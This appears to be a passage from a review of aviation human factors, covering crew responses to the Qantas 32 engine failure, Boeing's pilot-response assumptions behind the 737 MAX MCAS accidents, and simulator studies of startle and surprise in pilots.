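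The flow of ECAM warnings also kept the cabin crew, who had seen the damaged wing and leaking fuel, from getting through to the pilots. They tried to call the cockpit, including on an emergency channel that lights a lamp and sounds a horn, but the pilots mistook the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. According to the ATSB, this did not make the flight unsafe, but it delayed potentially important information. The airline also sent a message saying it had received multiple failure messages from the aircraft, which the pilots only had time to acknowledge.

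About nine minutes after the burst, the crew began to doubt ECAM. Some of its messages concerned the yellow hydraulic system, which the engines on the right wing power, although the damage was on the left. The pilots checked the engine and hydraulic pages and discussed the problem for some time. They decided that ECAM was probably working and that they should deal with its messages as they appeared.

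Airbus later told the investigators that every message was valid because it reflected an actual condition of the aircraft. But the captain, de Crespigny (2012), wrote in a reply to a reader in *QF32 Book* that while many checklists were correct, many others were not, because of failed sensors and incorrect system logic. His first rule was never to act on a single indication, so the crew looked for confirmation in related systems before starting a checklist.

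The green hydraulic system, which the left-hand engines power, shows how both statements could be true. Its fluid level appeared to be falling, and ECAM displayed an instruction to shut it down, so the crew did. Engineers later found that the system had lost no fluid. The real fault was in its monitoring wires, which the debris had cut. With the green system off, the aircraft lost its outer ailerons (which help to roll it), five more spoilers (panels that reduce lift) and the normal method of lowering the landing gear. In this case, following the procedure seems to have deprived the crew of equipment that the debris had not damaged.

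### Deciding to wait

The crew considered returning immediately, climbing, or circling in a holding pattern. They chose to hold because the aircraft was controllable and had ample fuel. They recalled checking the fuel and reviewing the decision frequently. They told air traffic control that they needed about 30 minutes and, after more discussion, also asked for a holding area within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the airport, which kept a runway close if things got worse.

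The crew spent about 50 minutes on the initial ECAM procedures. They also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that drives generators, to try to relieve some of the electrical problems, and checked each system page to see what still worked. They finished this work about 72 minutes after the burst, and said later that by then they had begun to understand the effects of the engine failure. In the terms of Landman's model, five experienced pilots needed more than an hour to build a frame that fitted the damaged aircraft, even with the autopilot flying.

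The crew looked for damage themselves as well as reading the displays. The second officer, Mark Johnson, went into the cabin, where a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger showed him fuel leaking from the left wing on the picture from the tail camera. From the lower deck, Johnson saw the damage itself and a trail of fuel about half a metre wide. He could not see the burst part of the engine from anywhere in the cabin.

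The crew were especially careful with fuel, and once spent eight minutes straight on the fuel page. They had started one transfer as part of the engine procedure, but chose not to start any more because they did not know whether the tanks and pipes were intact. The ATSB later found that if they had moved fuel forward from the tail tank, about half of it would have gone into a leaking tank and been lost. Leaving the fuel unevenly distributed also affected handling, but the effect was rated as minor in simulator tests.

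### Preparing to land

The landing calculation failed at first because of how the software added safety margins. The additional pilots entered the A380's maximum landing weight and nine failed systems. The program added a margin for every failed system at or below that weight, but only one margin above it. It therefore applied the margin nine times and calculated that the runway was too short. When the pilots entered the aircraft's actual weight of about 432 tonnes, 41 tonnes over the maximum, the program calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare on the 4,000-metre runway.

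A heavier aircraft therefore appeared to need less runway. The ATSB warned that such a result could increase a crew's workload, or lead them to delay landing or divert unnecessarily. Airbus has since changed the software.

Before leaving the holding pattern, the captain disconnected the autopilot to test how the aircraft handled, then reconnected it. The crew made further checks each time they changed the aircraft's configuration for landing. These checks gave the captain a feel for the aircraft before he had to fly it by hand, much as Bainbridge's plant operators got a feel for the plant by arriving early.

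He needed it on the approach. Without autothrust, he set the two outer engines to equal power and controlled the speed with the remaining inner engine. The autopilot disconnected twice, and the second time, at about 800 feet, he left it off and flew by hand. He added power after each of two low-energy alerts. A stall warning sounded at three feet, just before touchdown. Airbus later confirmed that all three warnings were genuine. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

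When the crew shut down the engines after landing, most of the cockpit screens went blank and the outer left engine kept running. Fuel was pouring from the left wing, and the temperature of one set of brakes had passed 900°C. While firefighters covered the fuel with foam, the crew kept the passengers on board, then sent them down stairs on the right-hand side. Flight attendants stayed at the other doors, ready to deploy the escape slides. The ATSB thought this was probably safer than an immediate evacuation, which could have injured people on the slides or put them near the running engine. Firefighters stopped the engine with foam about three hours after the aircraft landed.

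### How the captain and the cabin manager simplified the problem

Describing his approach to the magazine Flight Safety Australia, Captain de Crespigny recalled how Gene Kranz, a NASA flight director, had told his team during the Apollo 13 emergency to concentrate on what still worked in the spacecraft. De Crespigny called this inverting the logic. He said the alternative was to be overloaded by the lost systems and their knock-on effects, and he preferred to "build yourself basically a Cessna out of the parts that are left".

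The method makes sense as reframing. A complete diagnosis of the A380 would have required the crew to trace hundreds of cut wires and their effects, but to land it they needed to know whether they could steer, slow down, lower the wheels and stop. The display log fits his account, since the crew called up one system page after another once they had worked through the alerts. But the log cannot show when he changed his approach or whether the others were thinking the same way, so the explanation rests on what he said afterwards.

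The cabin manager, Michael von Reth, also had to narrow his attention. He told the Flight Safety Foundation that he spent perhaps half an hour "in overdrive" before he realised he could not keep up. He then handed the upper deck to his deputy and concentrated on communication with the cockpit. Alarms and lights were activating in the cabin, so he told his staff to disregard any problem they could not confirm by looking. The rule was useful on the ground, when a false evacuation command appeared and an experienced colleague had to tell a flight attendant to ignore it.

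Even so, he wrongly told passengers that the pilots were dumping fuel. He assumed they were because crews ordinarily do so before an early landing, but the damaged system made it impossible.

### How much of the outcome was skill?

There is good evidence that the crew performed well. They stabilised the aircraft within moments, tested doubtful information and avoided a harmful fuel transfer. Much of this was teamwork, although Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016) observed that publicity for the captain's book played up a "steely-eyed aviator" stereotype. De Crespigny credited his years flying military transports with teaching him to enjoy working in teams, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Group captain*.

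The crew was unusually large and experienced. Two extra captains were in the cockpit, one to assess de Crespigny and one to supervise the assessment. The usual crew was three pilots, according to *QF32* (Shorrock, 2019), an interview with de Crespigny. The five pilots had about 72,000 flying hours between them, and all had passed a proficiency check in the previous seven weeks. De Crespigny had the fewest hours on the A380, at 570.

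The ATSB found that the crew managed their workload by sharing tasks. The captain and first officer flew the aircraft and worked through the procedures, while the rest of the crew spoke to the passengers, inspected the damage and helped with the landing calculation. The investigators compared the crew's behaviour with a published list of nine team skills and judged them a competent team. They did not measure workload, and when they made the comparison they knew the flight had ended well and had no recording of its busiest hour.

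They also thought that, without the additional pilots, the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way, but might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks. They considered this unlikely to have made the flight less safe. That judgement is reasonable but untested, and a smaller crew would have had fewer people to notice mistakes.

The condition of the aircraft mattered at least as much. In April 2011 Airbus reproduced the failures in a simulator, with one of the Qantas pilots taking part. The pilots kept control in every fuel imbalance they tried, and with maximum braking they stopped with 1,000 to 1,500 metres of runway left. The real crew had eased off the brakes once they knew they could stop, so they could have stopped with more than the 150 metres that remained. The tests are strong evidence that the aircraft could still fly and land,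 but they don't show how well a crew can cope with a flood of alerts, because the pilots already knew the situation and Airbus was not testing their response to ECAM.

In a similar failure in 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst in cruise and disabled all the hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The crew's skill could not fully make up for the lost controls, and the aircraft crashed as they tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 111 of the 296 people on board. Chance also helped Qantas 32. One fragment missed the top of the fuselage by two centimetres, according to Flight Safety Australia, and a brief fire inside the punctured fuel tank went out by itself.

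Good weather, plentiful fuel and a long runway nearby gave the crew time to use their skill. Because they had all these advantages at once, this one flight cannot show which ones they could have done without. It also cannot show that the captain's method would work for other crews, or for his own crew with less time. The pilots asked for 30 minutes, spent 50 on the initial procedures and needed more than an hour to begin to understand the damage. If the fire in the tank had kept burning, they would have had to land with most of that work unfinished.

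## The Boeing 737 MAX and what its designers assumed pilots would do

The crew of Qantas 32 had more than an hour to work out what was wrong with their aircraft. Manufacturers cannot rely on pilots having that long, so when designing an automatic system they have to assume how quickly a crew will notice and deal with a failure. Boeing made such an assumption about a system on its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, one faulty sensor caused the system to push the nose down repeatedly, starting within minutes of take-off.

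The main source on Boeing's assumption is *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a recommendation report (ASR-19-01) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB reviewed parts of Boeing's safety analysis but relied on preliminary accident reports for information about the flights.

### How one sensor could push the nose down repeatedly

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their casings tended to lift the nose further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this and make the aircraft handle like its predecessor. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser's angle, or trim, with switches on the control wheel, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column.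 Pulling the column moves only the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. A pilot can use the elevators to oppose a badly set stabiliser, but has to pull harder the further it is out of position.

MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. It moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and moved it back once the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

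Because the faulty sensor kept reading too high, the measured angle never fell and MCAS never moved the stabiliser back. It activated again five seconds after each correction by the pilot. To stop MCAS, the crew had to use two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This also disabled the pilots' own trim switches, so they then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

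MCAS failed without any message to the pilots that it had done so. The flight manual and pilot training did not mention the system. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but it was not available on the Lion Air aircraft. The false reading did set off several conspicuous warnings about other problems, including a stall and unreliable speed and altitude. All three conditions that Woods and Sarter linked to automation surprise were present.

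### The crew that landed

The first crew known to have encountered the fault flew the Lion Air aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before it crashed. A mechanic had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read about 21 degrees too high. The installation test had not revealed the error. The captain had discussed the new sensor with an engineer and mentioned it in his crew briefing.

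The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for the whole flight. The captain held the nose at 15 degrees and left the engines at take-off thrust. This was close to the memorised manoeuvre that nobody carried out on Air France 447.

When the flaps were up, MCAS began to lower the nose. The pilots trimmed against it several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cut-out switches, then turned it back on, and the problem returned almost at once. He switched the motor off again and left it off. The crew had learned which system to disable, even though they had never heard of MCAS. They worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

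They also had help from an off-duty first officer, qualified on the MAX, travelling in the cockpit. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff investigated the accidents, he recognised what was happening and told the pilots how to stop it. South China Morning Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Boeing 737 MAX 8* gave the same account from unnamed sources. He had an advantage over the pilots because he was neither flying nor reading checklists. Even with his help, ThePrint reported, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS, and they had that long only because they kept trimming the nose back up.

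The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) quotes Indonesian investigators as saying it was "highly unusual" to continue to Jakarta with a stall warning active. After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cut-out switches, so the next crew did not know that using those switches had saved the flight.

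### Lion Air 610

On the morning of 29 October, two other pilots flew the aircraft out of Jakarta. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and within 40 seconds the first officer had called out disagreements in speed and altitude. The two altitude displays differed by about 250 feet, and he had to ask the controller how high the aircraft was.

Two minutes into the flight, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. Eight seconds after the movement began, the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, and at 11 seconds the crew first trimmed the nose up. MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended, so the long nose-down movements soon stopped, but the pilots had no way of knowing why. About two minutes later they retracted the flaps, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

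MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes, and for most of that time the captain successfully trimmed against it. The first officer had already spent more than a minute looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He read it out while answering the controller, who gave the crew seven heading changes in about five minutes. Neither pilot identified the stabiliser as the problem.

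Just over a minute before the recording ended, the captain asked the first officer to take the controls. MCAS then lowered the nose for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed against it for only about ten. He pulled on the column with 65 pounds of force, then 82, then 93 (about 42 kg). Indonesia's certification rules allow test forces of up to 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a sustained one. When the first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to a controller, answered that it was OK. Ten seconds later the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

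The captain had been countering MCAS for minutes and had presumably developed a feel for how much trim each activation required. The first officer took over without that feel, which was the difficulty Bainbridge had described. He had to take over from the captain while the crew was still taking over from the automation, and he had much less time to do it.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian crew had more information because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a change to the MAX flight manual in November 2018. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the cut-out switches and leave them there.

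On 10 March 2019, shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker activated, the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a Master Caution came on. Once the flaps were up, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain began trimming about three seconds after it stopped, but reversed only part of the movement. He fully countered a second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them.

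The pilots had identified the right switches, but too late for that to be enough. The stabiliser was still forcing the nose down, the electric trim no longer worked, and they had to keep pulling to stay level. The data show two brief electric trim inputs thirty-two seconds before impact, so the switches were probably back on. The pilots may have wanted the easier way to trim. Five seconds after the inputs, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

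### The safety assessment

Boeing's engineers had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not, as part of a functional hazard assessment. In this kind of assessment, a manufacturer lists what could go wrong and rates the severity of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how demanding the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training.

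Boeing rated an unintended activation of the MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", meaning it was a remote possibility that might reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload. This rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would feel the nose drop, pull back on the column and trim away the force. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would treat the problem as a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure that included setting the cut-out switches. Boeing expected none of this to require exceptional skill or strength.

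The recorded flights differed from each part of that expectation:

| What Boeing expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the movement from the trim wheel, flight path or column force | The crew of Lion Air 610 worked on unreliable airspeed and never identified a runaway stabiliser |
| Pilots trim away the force immediately | On both accident flights, the first trim correction came 11 or 12 seconds after the movement began |
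| The column alone, or trim, is enough to restore level flight | The Lion Air first officer pulled with 93 pounds while the aircraft descended |
| Pilots recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser | The movement was intermittent, because MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed |

The FAA guidance quoted by the NTSB assumes that pilots will take "immediate action" to relieve the force, but gives no number of seconds. The commonly cited figure is four seconds. ASIS, an association for security professionals, quoted it from the House committee's report as the response time that federal guidelines assume. ThePrint broke it down into one second to recognise the failure and three to react.

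Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended activation in a simulator. He called the condition "catastrophic". The House committee accused Boeing of withholding the result from the FAA. The pilot's response time is close to the delays on the accident flights, although diagnosing a fault is different from making a first trim correction.

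Reaction time mattered because one MCAS activation lasted only nine or ten seconds. If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate, a pilot who stops it after four seconds has less than half as much movement to correct as one who takes ten.

Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilot would trim the aircraft back to normal after each. Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a blog post, quotes this finding from a review by an international panel of regulators. The assumption holds only if the pilot fully corrects the trim every time. On both accident flights some corrections were incomplete, so the next activation began with the aircraft already out of trim.

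Satcom Guru argues that Boeing also underestimated the size of the movement, by assuming it would never exceed 0.6 units of trim. The first activation on Lion Air 610 moved the stabiliser 2.3 units. The NTSB's account is more favourable to Boeing on this point. When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 for use at lower speeds, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing concluded that the rating should stay the same.

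### What the simulator tests left out

For the tests, Boeing's engineers made the simulated stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this on a real flight, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no speed or altitude alerts to deal with.

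The NTSB's central finding is that Boeing did not examine how the full set of alerts would affect a crew's choice of procedure, either in its tests or in its written assessment. Boeing tested whether pilots could respond to a moving stabiliser when nothing else was wrong. On the real flights, the most conspicuous alerts indicated unreliable airspeed, and the first officer of Lion Air 610 looked for the checklist for that problem.

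Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to evaluate the response to an unintended MCAS activation regardless of the cause. It used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and the NTSB agreed that these were consistent with US regulations and FAA guidance. The approach is reasonable only if the fault looks the same whatever causes it, and here the cause determined what else the pilots saw, heard and felt. FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS* says Boeing was wrong to expect that pilots would first pull back and then trim out the force.

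Boeing's own documents and statements are very strong evidence that the tests omitted the alerts. How much the alerts delayed the crews is less certain. The NTSB drew on research showing that competing alerts can narrow attention and delay responses, but it did not rerun the tests with the alerts switched on. The test pilot took ten seconds to respond, which suggests that the assumed four seconds may have been optimistic even in a simulator. Three flights are too few to separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of surprise, poor documentation or differences in skill.

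### Maintenance, training and the crews' own mistakes

Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). They listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarised their conclusion that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. The investigators also found that the aircraft had been released with a possible recurring problem, the Los Angeles Times reported. A correct sensor test in Denpasar, or a complete entry in the maintenance log, might have kept it on the ground.

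According to his training record, the first officer also had difficulty with manual flying in 2016 and misunderstood stall recovery in 2017. But he had more than 4,000 hours on the 737, and the captain had more than 5,000. Boeing's assessment was supposed to predict the responses of qualified airline pilots like them.

Investigators disagreed more openly about Ethiopian 302. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian investigation named MCAS as the probable cause and focused on it alone. NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played a greater role than the design.

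That may be right about this crew, who left the aircraft out of trim and apparently turned the motor back on, but it does not justify Boeing's assumption. The three crews all responded differently, and the NTSB found that none of them, including the crew that landed, responded as Boeing had expected. The NTSB also cited a widely accepted principle that designers should limit the consequences of human error, whoever commits it. As with Air France 447, the people who made the safety case relied on the pilots' response as a safeguard without finding out how dependable it was.

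### Changes to the aircraft and the law

Boeing's repair reduced the need for a fast takeover. Boeing said the redesigned MCAS activates only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots can always override it with the column. The company also updated the manuals and training. The FAA approved the modified aircraft in November 2020.

Manufacturers could also make similar assumptions about other aircraft. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that help crews find the most urgent action. In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the certification assumptions and how the crews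 had reacted.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since 27 December 2022, the FAA may not certify a new type of airliner unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew to prioritise. Aircraft whose manufacturers applied before the Act became law are exempt. Under a separate provision, every newly built MAX must have safety enhancements approved by the FAA from one year after the agency certifies the 737-10, a larger version. Three years after that certification, the requirement extends to every MAX in operation.

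Under the Act, the FAA must also include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from US and foreign carriers, when it evaluates training for a new airliner, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. This is a sensible correction, since test pilots are a poor sample of the people who will fly the aircraft.

Progress on the assumptions is harder to establish. The U.S. Department of Transportation has reported that the FAA proposed new requirements for system safety assessments and completed a preliminary review of its assumptions about pilot response. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) made pilot response time one of twelve topics for its own recommendations, and Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz reviewed human factors research for the FAA in 2024. These reviews and proposals can lead to a better standard, but they do not require manufacturers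 to meet one.

The U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* contains the provision that deals most directly with the MAX's failure. An applicant for a new or amended certificate must show that the design accounts for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. These assumptions must rest on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and must reflect the scientific consensus among human factors experts. Under the Code as published in April 2026, this duty begins only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations that the Act calls for. The Code does not record whether the FAA has issued them, and it sets no maximum or minimum response time.

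## Simulator experiments with startled and surprised pilots

Researchers cannot tell from the 737 MAX accidents how much of the pilots' delay came from startle or surprise. In a simulator, they can give many pilots the same failure, change one thing at a time and measure the difference. Only a few teams have done this, usually with 12 to 26 pilots. In the two experiments with the most detailed results, the pilots were already flying the aircraft when the event began, so these experiments are better evidence about startle and surprise than about taking over from automation.

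### Recovery after a loud noise

Around 1970, Thackray and Touchstone studied how well people recovered on a tracking task after a loud noise. A tracking task measures how closely a person can keep a moving marker on target with a hand control. In this and similar experiments of the period, tracking was worse for about two seconds and returned to normal within ten.

Performance took longer to recover on tasks that required more thought. People did worse at matching visual patterns for up to 31 seconds after a startling stimulus and had trouble with continuous mental subtraction. Diarra and colleagues based their estimate for information processing partly on this early work.

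The main weakness is that the noise was harmless and the participants did not have to work out its cause. In *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses*, Sehlström, Ljungberg and colleagues (2022) cite Thackray's argument that harmless and threatening startles rely on the same mechanisms, but harmless ones have smaller effects. If so, the early figures probably underestimate the disruption in a real emergency.

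### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether it matters that pilots in training usually know which emergency is coming. They gave 18 airline pilots emergencies familiar from training, sometimes presented as they are in training and sometimes unexpectedly. When the emergencies were unexpected, the pilots took longer to respond and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned.

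In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues noted that Casner and colleagues did not report a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the unexpected events had surprised the pilots. They pointed out that a 2014 study by Schroeder and colleagues, which also found that surprised pilots struggled with learned procedures, had no comparison group, so the pilots might have struggled without the surprise. Landman and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these problems.

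In *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, Martin, Murray and colleagues (2016) startled pilots during an approach in a Boeing 737 simulator and found considerable cognitive impairment in about a third of them. Pilots also took longer to respond to an event when a startling stimulus came with it. Martin and colleagues were interested in fear-potentiated startle, the stronger reaction people have when they are startled in a situation they already consider threatening. An approach is a sensible place to look for it because the aircraft is close to the ground. But the pilots did not have to respond to a surprising event, so the experiment cannot show how startle affects a pilot who also has to work out what has gone wrong. It also does not explain why the other pilots coped better.

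### An unexpected stall

The stall experiment by Landman, Groen and colleagues is the most direct test of how surprise affects pilots' use of a well-known procedure. Twenty male airline pilots, with an average of nearly 7,000 flying hours, flew a moving simulator one at a time. Shortly before the test, they were briefed on stall recovery and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last upset until they could recover without setting off the stall warning, overspeeding or putting too much load on the aircraft.

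Each pilot then experienced the same stall twice. The researchers caused it with a sudden tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the trim moved silently towards nose-up. None of the pilots noticed the trim moving. Before one of the stalls, they knew that the aircraft would stall when they crossed a landmark and that they would have to recover.

Before the other stall, the researchers misled the pilots by telling them that this part of the session was about illusions of motion. They asked the pilots to climb over a landmark and notice how the change in pitch felt. About five seconds before the landmark, they asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale displayed beside the throttles. The stall began while the pilots were looking away from their instruments. Some pilots had the surprise stall first and others had it second.

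The researchers scored each recovery on four criteria based on the FAA's procedure:

- The pilot disconnects the autothrottle early.
- The pilot's first control movement lowers the nose.
- The pilot reduces the load on the wing quickly and for long enough to keep the stall warning from continuing or returning.
- The pilot uses the pitch trim to help.

Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer criteria when the stall surprised them, and five of those met three fewer. The other six met the same number both times. For each criterion, the share of pilots who met it fell by 25 to 50 percentage points.

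Every pilot said afterwards that he had not expected an upset at the landmark, so the deception had worked. Ratings of surprise, startle and workload were higher for the unexpected stall, as was skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. Ratings of anxiety did not differ significantly, and heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute in both conditions. The pilots performed worse in the unexpected stall, but without any clear sign that they were more afraid. This fits the idea that they first had to replace the wrong frame. One pilot said that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

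The experiment's main weakness is that the pilots were distracted as well as surprised. A pilot who is looking at a sickness scale will notice a falling airspeed late, whether or not he expects it. The pilots considered the distraction realistic, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of surprise. The researchers also could not train the pilots to full proficiency, and some pilots missed criteria even when they knew the stall was coming. The researchers therefore did not rule out that thorough training would protect against surprise.

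All the pilots, including those who missed a criterion, recovered without coming close to a critical safety limit. The experiment is good evidence that surprise makes pilots less likely to follow a procedure they have just practised, but it does not show how often surprise would cause a crash.

### How researchers measure startle and surprise

In the stall experiment, pilots rated their startle and surprise from 0 to 10, answering one question for each, such as "Were you startled by the upset?" Single questions are quick, but researchers can't easily tell whether everybody understands them the same way. *Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, describes the development of two longer questionnaires.

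Chen took 14 statements about surprise and seven about startle from the research literature. Seven experts judged how relevant the statements were, and 19 remained. Then 81 people rated those 19 after each of nine video clips. Chen used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, and ended up with 11 statements in two groups.

Six of the eleven statements form the Startle Inventory, including "It made me physically flinch" and "It shocked me". The other five form the Surprise Inventory, including "I did not see it coming". People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. Two single-line scales can be used when time is short.

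In a later test with 26 professional pilots, two separate scales fitted the answers better than one combined scale, which supported the distinction between the two reactions. The questionnaires still depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The Startle Inventory also asks about fear, anger, stress and frustration, so a high score can reflect more than the brief reflex. Chen included these emotions to capture startle strong enough to matter in flight.

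### Eight scenarios and a spoken-number task

The same 26 pilots took part in the experiment that Chen and colleagues published in March 2026. Fourteen were captains, 11 were first or second officers, and one flew outside the airlines. Each flew alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. Eight times in about two hours, they had to fly all or part of a circuit around a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and land.

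Two of the flights were uneventful. Three included the lightning strike, the blank display and the false stall warning described at the beginning, none of which required the pilot to intervene. The remaining three upset the aircraft, and the pilot had to correct it by hand:

- The right engine failed during the climb, so the aircraft turned and rolled.
- The left flap stayed up when the pilot extended the flaps, so the aircraft rolled.
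- A piece of heavy cargo broke loose after take-off and slid towards the tail with a loud noise, so the nose pitched up violently.

During each event the pilots also heard ten spoken numbers in 28 seconds and clicked a button once for an odd number or twice for an even one. The researchers told them always to put flying first. Performance on a second task shows how much attention a person has left over, so a pilot absorbed by an emergency should answer more slowly or make more mistakes. To find how much longer each pilot took to answer in flight, the researchers subtracted the pilot's average reaction time while parked on the runway. They also played some sets of numbers at other moments, so that the pilots would not learn to expect an event whenever they heard numbers.

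Chen and colleagues reported the following averages for each scenario. Startle and surprise are on the five-point scales, and the changes compare performance in flight with performance on the runway.

| Scenario | Manual correction needed | Extra reaction time (seconds) | Change in correct answers (percentage points) | Startle | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Yes | 0.46 | −30 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
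| Uneven flaps | Yes | 0.33 | −13 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Cargo shift | Yes | 0.33 | −13 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| False stall warning | No | 0.29 | −10 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Blank display | No | 0.17 | −2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Lightning strike | No | 0.12 | −5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Normal take-off | No | 0.13 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Normal landing | No | 0.09 | −2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The researchers estimated the effects of startle and surprise with a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios and between pilots. In effect, they tested whether pilots answered more slowly than expected, given the pilot and the event, when they found the event more startling than the others did.

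Reaction time rose by an estimated 49 milliseconds for each extra point of startle, though anything from about 15 to 83 milliseconds would be consistent with the data. For surprise, the estimate was 2 milliseconds per point, which was not statistically significant. Neither reaction significantly affected accuracy, but each pilot heard only ten numbers per event, so the measure was coarse, and the task may have been too easy to reveal small differences.

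The link between startle and slower answers does not prove that startle caused the delay. The pilots filled in the questionnaires after each flight, and a pilot who had struggled with an event might have remembered it as more startling.

The result for surprise is also weaker evidence than it looks that surprise is harmless. Surprise differed mostly between scenarios, averaging about 4 for most of the failures and 2 for the normal flights. Because the model adjusted for scenario, its estimate was based only on the smaller differences between pilots in the same scenario. When the researchers compared the eight scenario averages, they found more slowing in the more surprising scenarios, with a correlation of 0.72. But eight averages are very few, and the surprising scenarios also differed in other ways.

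The pilots also had little to work out. A failed engine has a known remedy, and the pilots could safely ignore a blank display when they had a backup. The researchers suggested that their events may not have been complex enough to require much reframing. The theory predicts that surprise does most harm in situations like the hour of conflicting messages on Qantas 32 or the confusion on Air France 447, and none of the simulated events resembled these.

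### Why manual control slowed pilots more

The three events that required manual control slowed the pilots most. Even after the model allowed for startle and surprise, reaction times during the engine failure were 257 milliseconds longer than on a normal take-off. The equivalent figures were 131 milliseconds for the uneven flaps and 137 for the cargo shift.

Workload most likely explains the delay. A pilot whose aircraft is rolling has to repeatedly watch the attitude, move the controls and judge the response. The pilots had been told to put flying ahead of answering the numbers, so some of the delay was good prioritising. Lightning was more startling than the engine failure but left the pilots with nothing to correct, and on average they answered as quickly as on a normal take-off.

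The time course fits this explanation. In every scenario with a failure or a lightning strike, reaction times were longest for the first number after the event. They recovered quickly after the lightning and the blank display, but stayed elevated for the whole 28 seconds when the pilot had to control the aircraft. The false stall warning also had a lasting effect, possibly because it kept sounding.

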